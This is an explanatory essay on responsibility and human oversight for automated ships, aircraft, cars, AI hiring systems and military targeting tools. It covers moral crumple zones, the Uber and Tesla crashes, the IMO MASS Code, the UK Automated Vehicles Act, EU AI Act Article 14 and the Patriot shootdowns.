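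Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) objects that the argument is incoherent, because it treats the machine as making real decisions for which it is not responsible. He holds that either the machine makes its own decisions and is responsible for them, or the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. Children seem to be a counterexample, since a ten-year-old makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Even Simpson and Müller accept that this can leave a gap in responsibility when a child kills someone and his parents could not have foreseen it, and they deny only that it excuses people who hand a child a weapon.

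### When is it acceptable that nobody is to blame?

Some accidents are nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller think this is often acceptable. They describe a bridge that collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, killing people. Its engineers could have built it to survive the flood, but the money would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". If the engineers built the bridge to that level, the authorities inspected it and the drivers obeyed the weight limit, the deaths are tragic but no one is to blame.

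They apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, provided the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and keep that risk as low as the technology allows.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it as well as on the average. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everyone, and about 20 die. Another nearly eliminates it for 19 million people but makes it five times higher for the remaining million, and about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people whose risk it raises could reasonably object. A navigation program might similarly reduce collisions overall while causing more of them with small fishing boats, and a shipowner could not excuse those collisions by citing the lower total.

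Investigators may also find it impossible to tell from a single accident whether a machine is good enough. If a regulator allows a docking computer one serious accident in 100,000 dockings, the injured dockworker's case cannot establish whether the computer meets that limit. Twelve accidents in a million dockings would be consistent with the limit, but 30 would almost certainly mean that the computer had exceeded it. An inquiry into one collision may therefore blame the master for an accident that investigators could explain only by examining the fleet's records.

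*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) objects that this approach assumes what it needs to establish. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still debating what it means for AI. A limit set "as low as technologically feasible" also seems to leave the judgment to engineers, who might honestly conclude that they did everything possible when the public would have expected more. Courts once relied entirely on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but have moved away from this partly because professionals can be too lenient with one another. The objection shows that the company that sells the docking computer shouldn't decide how many accidents are acceptable. It doesn't show that someone must be to blame for every harm, and the paper accepts that some gaps in blame are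 unavoidable.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has focused on blame and overlooked other kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. They distinguish four responsibility gaps.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a fair excuse for the harm | A crash that no driver, carmaker or software supplier could have predicted or prevented alone |
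| Moral accountability | People can't explain their decisions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials can't explain their decisions to citizens | A private contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes with welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it | A manager considers only the technical benefits of an AI system |

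All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have always had accidents to which many people each contributed too little to deserve much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds contributors, such as the suppliers of software and data, and makes it harder to work out what each of them did.

Closing one gap may leave the others open. If every shipowner paid into a fund that compensated anyone hurt by a docking computer, the injured dockworker would get his money without proving that anyone was at fault. But nobody would have to tell him what went wrong, and a rich company might treat its contributions as an ordinary cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that liability rules don't penalize people who take risks but happen to harm no one. A technician who skipped a hundred sensor checks would owe nothing if no accident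 followed.

Better explanations from the machine would help the doctor, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think they are neither enough nor always necessary. If experts can explain an accident months later, that doesn't mean anyone could have prevented it. And a manager who puts a car on a public road knowing that nobody can predict what it will do is to blame for that decision, even if nobody can explain how the car's software works.

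### The moral crumple zone

John Danaher, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite, warned in 2016 that when nobody deserves blame, people may look for a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the likely scapegoat as a human who had little control over the system, and calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

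Elish's main example is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Yet managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. A presidential commission described these wider problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

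Elish also discusses the pilots of Air France 447, whose instruments and training contributed to their mistakes. Both examples show operators who took more than their share of the blame, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often this happens. The idea has some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when the two shared control and both made mistakes.

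However, people with limited control still have some control. The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps, and investigators who ignored this would have learned less about how to design a control room. Whether someone is a moral crumple zone depends on how her share of the blame compares with her share of control.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

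The NTSB reported in 2019 that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 miles an hour, the car was then about 110 metres away, roughly twice the distance a driver needs to react and stop. But the system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The system classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement. When it finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

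Vasquez was looking down for most of those seconds. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also found that Arizona had not overseen the tests properly.

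Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, the driver, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She had working brakes and a steering wheel, and her job was to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had asked her to monitor an automated system alone for hours, a task that decades of experiments had shown people do badly. A manager could have protected people on every trip by restoring the second crew member or keeping the Volvo's emergency braking on, while Vasquez could protect only the people in front of her own car, and only as long as she could concentrate.

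Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reach a similar conclusion. They argue that Uber chose to test unsafe features on public roads to develop them faster, and that Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Uber and the authorities therefore seem to share the moral blame and to owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation, whatever a criminal court decides about the driver.

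### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a theory with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, including its people, machines and organisation, responds to the relevant human reasons and facts around it. One way to test this is to change a reason and see whether the system's behaviour changes. For example, a diver in the water beside the pier gives the captain a good reason not to dock. The system meets the condition if the ship then stays away, whether the computer detects the diver or the harbour master calls someone who stops the ship.

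Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to know enough about what it can and can't do. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does, and must be able to live up to that responsibility. The M-5 fails this condition because Daystrom knows how the computer works but dismisses a crewman's death, while Kirk takes his duty seriously but doesn't understand the computer.

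Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a car with no human supervisor could be under meaningful human control in a dedicated lane with signs it can read. By the same reasoning, a fighter jet that pulls itself up after its pilot passes out could also be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the pilot's reason to stay alive and its engineers know its limits well.

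A captain who supervises a machine that outperforms her may fail both conditions. Suppose her routing program, which has a better safety record than she does, proposes a 60-mile detour that she doesn't understand. The program is responding to her reasons if the detour is meant to avoid dangerous waves, but it may not be if the detour is meant to save the owner a fee. She can't tell which it is, so she can't tell whether the tracking condition is met. She could reject every route she doesn't understand, but that would probably make the voyage less safe, and safety is one of her reasons.

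The person overseeing the program may fail the tracing condition because she sees too few of its errors to learn its limits. She may also lose the skill to recognise those errors. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes this risk for pathologists who use AI to identify cancer cells in bone marrow. Gitau also points out that it remains unresolved whether the doctor, the developer or the hospital should answer for a wrong diagnosis.

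The best reply is that the conditions apply to the whole system, of which the captain is only one part. Tracing requires one suitable person, who could be a safety manager on shore with records of 50,000 voyages and the power to withdraw the program. The captain's responsibility could be narrower. If she knew that the program was unreliable among fishing boats, even without knowing why, she would be to blame for leaving it in charge there.

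This reply keeps the theory intact, but it also means that blame should depend on who has the knowledge and power. If the safety manager can judge the program and the captain can't, the manager should be responsible for its routes, even though a ship's master has legal duties that she can't simply pass to him. The theory also leaves open how much knowledge is enough, and whose reasons should prevail when the owner wants to save fuel and the crew want calmer water. A company could claim to satisfy both conditions by choosing the answers that suit it.

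### Accepting responsibility in advance

Perhaps the captain could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the program does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose this for military robots and call it "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough standing would accept responsibility for a robot's actions before anyone knew what they would be, in exchange for the prestige of her office.

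Such an agreement can settle who has to explain an accident and who has to pay for it, but it can't make the captain guilty. A government minister may resign over a mistake that a clerk made without the minister's knowledge, and people may respect him for it, but he did not make the mistake. If the captain did everything right and the program failed, her promise gives the injured man someone to talk to, and perhaps an apology, but it doesn't mean that anyone wronged him.

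The agreement would also punish captains for bad luck. Suppose a docking computer has one serious accident per 100,000 dockings, and a captain supervises 200 dockings a year for 30 years. She has about a 6 per cent chance of an accident over her career. Among 100 equally careful captains, about six would have an accident and lose their reputations, though they had done nothing different from the other 94. If each accident cost €10 million, none of the six could pay for it.

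Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer for what he can't control is weaker if the officer agreed to take the blame and could have refused. A captain who will lose her job unless she signs has not freely agreed. Her signature could also make the ship less safe by letting a manager pass the blame to her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, which here would mean fixing the program.

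It would be fairer for her to accept responsibility for what she can assess. She can't check each of the program's decisions, but she can judge its record, much as a patient can choose a surgeon without understanding the operation. She could answer for using the program in conditions the company has tested it for, for reporting its failures, and, if she has had enough practice, for taking over when it leaves those conditions.

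In return, the company would have to give her the test results and accident records for the whole fleet, including records from other owners' ships if it can get them. It would have to let her refuse to use the program, or delay a departure, without harming her career. Since an update can change how the program behaves, she should be able to reconsider whenever the company installs one. She would also need a record of what the program detected and did, because she can't explain an accident without one. If she keeps to her side of the agreement, the company should pay for the damage and for her lawyer. Prestige and a higher salary might persuade her to sign, but they wouldn't help her prevent an accident.

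If the company won't show her the accident records or let her keep the ship in port, she should refuse to sign. The manager who chose the program has presumably seen the records and can withdraw it from the whole fleet, so he could sign instead.

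## How does the law assign responsibility for automated ships, aircraft and cars?

The law often decides who is responsible for the program, leaving the captain or manager no choice. At sea and in the air, the law keeps the human commander responsible however much the machine does. For cars that truly drive themselves, the British Parliament has chosen to make a company responsible for the driving. In the United States, a jury in 2025 divided the blame for one fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer.

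### A ship's master may be ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore do work the crew would otherwise do. It took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to apply it for now.

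Under the code, every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. She may work from a remote operations centre on land, but if anyone is on board, she should be there too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment and each has time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The code therefore allows a human on the loop.

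Under the code, the crew and remote operators should also be able to understand the information the system gives them, supervise it, check its decisions where appropriate and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The master must approve the voyage plan before the software uses it. The owner must define the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, and a ship outside those conditions should enter a planned "fallback state", such as stopping in open water.

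Under the code, the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without any risk to the task. This looks too optimistic. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why a person who has been watching a machine for hours usually can't do this. The code also says that companies should design watch duties that keep people attentive and that remote operators must meet the same standard of qualification as officers at sea, but it doesn't explain how to keep someone attentive to a system that rarely requires intervention.

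In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) says the code contradicts itself by defining autonomous systems as those that work without human intervention and then requiring human oversight. She worked from a draft, but the final text has both features. They are easier to reconcile than she suggests, since software can steer without help while someone stands ready to intervene. The real conflict is financial, because owners buy the software partly to save on staff, and they save less the more of its decisions staff have to check.

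The legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz is more worried about a "capability gap", in which a master has responsibility without the information, time or authority to exercise it (*The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*). Remote centres that serve several ships could easily create one. Suppose one person oversees five ships, and each needs her full attention for six minutes an hour, at unrelated times. At least two ships will need her at once for about five minutes an hour, or nearly two hours a day. Bad weather would make this worse, because it tends to affect several ships at once.

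### Who pays after a collision at sea?

The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships doesn't allocate liability and leaves it to other maritime rules, as the law firm Hill Dickinson points out in *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*. The master is responsible for operating the ship safely, which da Luz separates from legal liability. In *Act now, not later*, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper expects governments and courts to settle the matter, and says liability was always going to be the hardest question for countries to agree on.

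Most countries' collision law goes back to a 1910 convention under which owners pay in proportion to their ships' faults. If nobody was at fault, each side bears its own losses. These rules work tolerably well when an officer misreads the radar, but less well when a thoroughly tested program makes a rare mistake, because the victim may be unable to show that anyone was careless.

Strict liability would help a person harmed by an autonomous ship, because the ship's owner would have to pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Maritime lawyers raised two objections to the idea in Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG SubGroup March 2025* (2025). One was that it might penalise owners who adopt modern technology to reduce risk. Whether it would depends on how much safer the technology is. Suppose that an ordinary ship has three collisions in 10,000 voyages, each costing the other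 side €1 million, and is wholly at fault in two of them and blameless in the third. Its owner pays €2 million. If an autonomous ship has only one such collision over the same number of voyages, its owner pays €1 million under strict liability. The owner would be worse off than with the ordinary ship only if the autonomous ship had more than two.

The other objection was that it is unfair to make the autonomous ship pay when the other vessel caused the collision. That justifies reducing the payment when the victim was at fault, but not making every blameless victim prove that a program was defective.

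The code may still affect who wins in court. Da Luz notes that practice under the code could shape what regulators and the industry consider reasonable. A judge might then ask why an owner ignored it. Under the code, owners should also keep records detailed enough to reconstruct the software's decisions for at least 30 days, and give them to investigators on request. A master who acted promptly on a late warning would need those records to defend herself.

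The IMO (2026) plans a mandatory version of the code. In December 2026 its safety committee is due to start designing a trial period in which governments gain experience with the voluntary code. Work on the mandatory version should follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) gives 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. The committee could also adopt the mandatory code before the trial period ends.

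That would be a pity, because the trial could show whether remote masters can do what the code expects. Da Luz wants it to cover failed overrides, near misses and handovers between centres, as well as counting voyages without casualties. He is right that the count is not enough, because serious accidents are so rare that a short trial might not include one even if no master was paying attention.

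### The pilot in command

Aviation law also gives one person the final say. International rules make the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft whether or not he is handling the controls, so using an autopilot doesn't reduce his responsibility. U.S. regulations make him "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation, give him final authority over it, and let him break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

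The pilot in command has final authority over an aircraft, but he shouldn't always back his own judgement. Under the rule adopted after the Überlingen collision, for example, he must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it.

Manufacturers would like to reduce the number of pilots. Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to look into flights with a single pilot at the controls, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights with only one pilot in the cockpit most of the time, and aimed to have them ready by 2025. That year, EASA's research found that current technology could not guarantee the same level of safety as two pilots.

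Supporters of flying with one pilot during cruise argue that very little happens then and that airlines are short of pilots. Critics reply that two pilots check each other and share the work in a crisis. The Air France 447 emergency began at cruising height, which gives the critics some support. But the plane crashed even though a colleague was telling the copilot at the controls to descend, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety.

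American regulators have recently moved towards two pilots for some business jets. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA stopped issuing the exemptions in September 2026. Some holders had kept incomplete records, and the agency found falsified checks. The FAA also calculated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of certain other Citation jets also flown by one pilot. This is limited evidence for a second pilot, because it doesn't show how either group would have done with two.

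EASA is still preparing for more automation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards aviation-specific requirements for AI. A computer may therefore take over more of a pilot's work well before it replaces the second pilot.

### Britain protects the person in the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a car as driving itself only if it can travel safely and legally without needing anyone to watch the car or the road in order to step in immediately. If a person has to keep watching, as with most driver-assistance systems today, that person is still the driver and the existing rules for drivers apply.

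A car that passes this test needs government authorisation, and a company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The company may be the carmaker or a software developer, but it must have the money and competence to meet its obligations.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system drives. She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She must still be fit to drive, and she is responsible for duties such as insurance and children's seat belts. If she needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand", which gives her a set time to do so. Her immunity lasts until that time runs out or she takes control. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

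The Act fits the evidence on vigilance much better than the ship code does. It expects a person to notice a clear demand, which people do far more reliably than they notice a silent fault. It doesn't require her to watch a machine for hours and then punish her if she does it badly.

Some journeys will have no user-in-charge at all, as in a driverless taxi. A licensed operator then has to oversee the trip.

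Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information, and its senior managers may be guilty too. But it doesn't face a charge of dangerous driving in the user's place, so a fatal crash could lead to no driving charge against anyone. Regulators can, however, correct a fault in every car that runs the software, which convicting one driver would not achieve.

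Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, but may receive less if partly to blame.

The 2024 Act also requires ministers to set safety principles under which authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The requirement also gives elected politicians some say over how many accidents are acceptable, instead of leaving that entirely to engineers. How well any of this works is unknown. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system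 in force in the second half of 2027.

### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

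McGee settled a separate lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla blamed him alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which Tesla blamed the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. But Benavides Leon had never agreed to use Autopilot and couldn't have misused it.

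Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. McGee had admitted that he wasn't driving safely, but also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom wrote that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also thought that drivers might have trouble getting to the warnings in the manual on the car's touchscreen. According to WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, the jury then had to consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it in unsafe conditions and it didn't monitor their attention well enough, and whether Tesla's marketing had suggested that Autopilot could safely do more than it could.

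In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to vacate the $243 million verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side responds that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver, McGee, about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia back Tesla and want the court to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory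 damages (iFeng, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*). That limit would cut the total to about $172 million.

Business groups have told the court that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*), while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that such awards encourage safer ones (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the answer. But a manufacturer that pays for only a third of the harm in such crashes has a weak financial reason to prevent them, which punitive damages strengthen.

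The UK Act wouldn't have protected McGee. Autopilot needed a driver who watched the road, so he would have been an ordinary driver, and a British prosecutor could have charged him. The Act does make it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think the car drives itself, a misunderstanding the Florida jury had to consider six years after the crash. Under British law, a driver can know in advance whether she is responsible for the driving. A jury's decision is harder to predict, but the Florida jury could find that a careless driver and a badly designed system had both contributed to a death.

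### One collision under two rules

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship hits a small wooden fishing boat at night and injures its skipper. The boat gives a weak radar echo, and the ship's software detects it only 40 seconds before the collision. The software alerts the master, at a remote centre on land. She overrides the software at once, but the ship needs three minutes to turn clear. The owner had tested the software among large vessels but never among small boats.

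Under the ship code, the master was responsible for the ship's safe operation, so she has to explain the collision. The records show that she reacted as fast as anyone could. She had the authority to override the software but not the ample time that the code calls for, and the owner had sent the ship into waters that nobody had tested it for. An investigator who read the whole code would probably criticise the owner more than the master, but one who read only the sentence about the master's responsibility might put her in the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

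The injured skipper has to claim against the owner under ordinary maritime law. He has a good case because of the missing tests. If the owner had tested the software properly and this were a rare failure, the skipper might get nothing.

Suppose Parliament had extended the car rule to ships. A company would have had to get the software authorised and take responsibility for how it steered. The master could not be prosecuted for the collision, because 40 seconds to perform a three-minute manoeuvre isn't a fair chance to take over. The ship's insurer would pay the skipper whether or not the tests had been adequate, and could then seek to recover the money from the company. A regulator could suspend the software on every ship that used it before another ship encountered a wooden boat.

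The two rules give more similar results if the master is careless. Suppose the software detected the boat ten minutes before the collision and prompted her to take over within two minutes, but she was watching a film. She would deserve blame under the ship code, and she would lose her immunity under the car rule when the two minutes ran out. The insurer would still pay the skipper, and the regulator would still ask why the ship hadn't slowed down by itself when she failed to respond.

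The car rule couldn't cover all of a master's duties. International law requires ships to help people in danger at sea, so after the collision someone has to get the skipper out of the water. Da Luz notes that the ship code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew. A master on land can send the ship back and call the coastguard, but she can't save anyone unless the owner has fitted that equipment. It would make sense for her to keep responsibility for rescue, cargo and the decision to sail, while a company answered for the steering.

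### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority.

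Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. It requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the system's output automatically or too much. Awareness helps only modestly, because training students about the bias didn't help them notice what the computer failed to flag in a study by Skitka and colleagues. A hiring manager who has learned about the bias may double-check a strange recommendation, but she is unlikely to notice a good applicant the system never showed her.

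When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who reviews the match alongside a colleague may add very little.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to the car or the ship in these examples. The Act leaves most rules for vehicles, civil aircraft and marine equipment to the EU's laws for those products, but it obliges the European Commission to take requirements such as human oversight into account when it updates those laws. This is one reason EASA is working on its own rules.

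The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, which gives companies more time to find out whether their overseers can do the job.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice, and that because lawmakers assume they can, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a doubtful program,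 assign an official to oversee it, and tell critics that a human makes the decision. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, rather than let the programs run alone. He also wants them to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

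Human oversight is seldom the only protection. The ship code also requires risk assessments, tests, defined operating conditions and fallback states, and the AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. A regulator could reject a dangerous system under those rules even if a human supervised it. But regulators and manufacturers may demand less of the other protections if they believe a person will catch any remaining problems, as Boeing did with MCAS.

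People who oversee automated systems can also do more than catch errors. An official hearing an appeal from someone whose benefits a program has stopped may learn about an illness that was never in the data. Her override is much more likely to help than one by someone who approves 300 decisions a day. Green's evidence is strongest against the second kind of oversight, and a law that used the same word for both would not distinguish them.

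His own remedy could fail in the same way, because an agency that can turn human approval into a formality can probably do the same with a written justification, especially if the reviewers know less about the system than the company that sells it. The remedy works only if the evidence could count against the agency.

A shipping regulator could ask for evidence of that kind. Before approving a remote centre, it could stage 100 surprise failures in a simulator, at random times during ordinary watches, and count how often the master took over safely. If the master succeeded 60 times, the regulator could estimate that the human backup fails about 40% of the time, give or take about ten percentage points. It could then approve the ship only if the software and its fallback states were safe enough with a backup that failed that often.

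## Does human approval keep commanders in control of AI-assisted strikes?

Armed forces that use AI to find targets say that a human makes the final decision to strike, and nothing published so far contradicts them. But an officer who approves a strike from a list that software assembled and ranked controls only the last step. The worst errors that came to light in 2026 entered the process much earlier.

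### What happens before anyone approves

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 data sources, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. American officials gave The New York Times (2026) a more modest account of Claude's role, saying that it points out places of interest to intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

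An officer might receive a list of 40 buildings ranked by importance, each with a suggested weapon and a paragraph on why the strike is lawful. She can refuse any strike. But if a report that would have kept the twelfth building off the list is in a database the system doesn't read, she will never see it. She will probably look hardest at the buildings near the top. The legal paragraph also gives her an argument for each strike before she has looked for one against it.

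War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which software determines a commander's options. It also points out that a lawful strike can be a bad idea, as when an enemy commander is located while he is in secret ceasefire talks. A system that ranks targets by military importance would put him near the top. Unless someone has entered information about the talks, the officer deciding whether to approve the strike may have only minutes to find out why the man shouldn't be a target.

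The list can also pressure her to work faster. If it grows faster than she can check it, each extra minute she spends on one building makes her look like the cause of the delay.

### How many seconds per target?

The United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of targets and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be the right figure if one person had reviewed them all, one after another, without sleeping. More generally, the time available per check is

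t = R × T / (N × k)

where R is the number of reviewers at work at any moment, T is the length of the period, N is the number of targets to review and k is the number of people who must check each one. The table is an illustration, because the military hasn't published how many people reviewed the targets.

| Reviewers at work | Targets to review in 24 hours | Checks per target | Time per check |
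|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 min 26 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 14 min 24 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 7 min 12 s |
| 10 | 3,000 (one strike for every three nominations) | 2 | 2 min 24 s |

A larger staff doesn't help a commander who has to approve every strike herself. She still has only 86 seconds for each, so she can only trust that the people and software below her checked it.

The real reviewers may have had longer, because militaries prepare lists of fixed targets well before a war. Even in a hurry, an army can make time for review by assigning more people. Comparing old and new satellite images of 1,000 buildings, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, or 14 people working one 12-hour shift. Finding 14 people who can do it may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs, according to The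 Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies had already learned from the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, that human approval may add little. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed several factors. The computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the weapons Iraq had. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew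 couldn't easily check with anyone who had more information. The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computers were showing a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. Nobody had decided to fire, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had approved a wrong recommendation.

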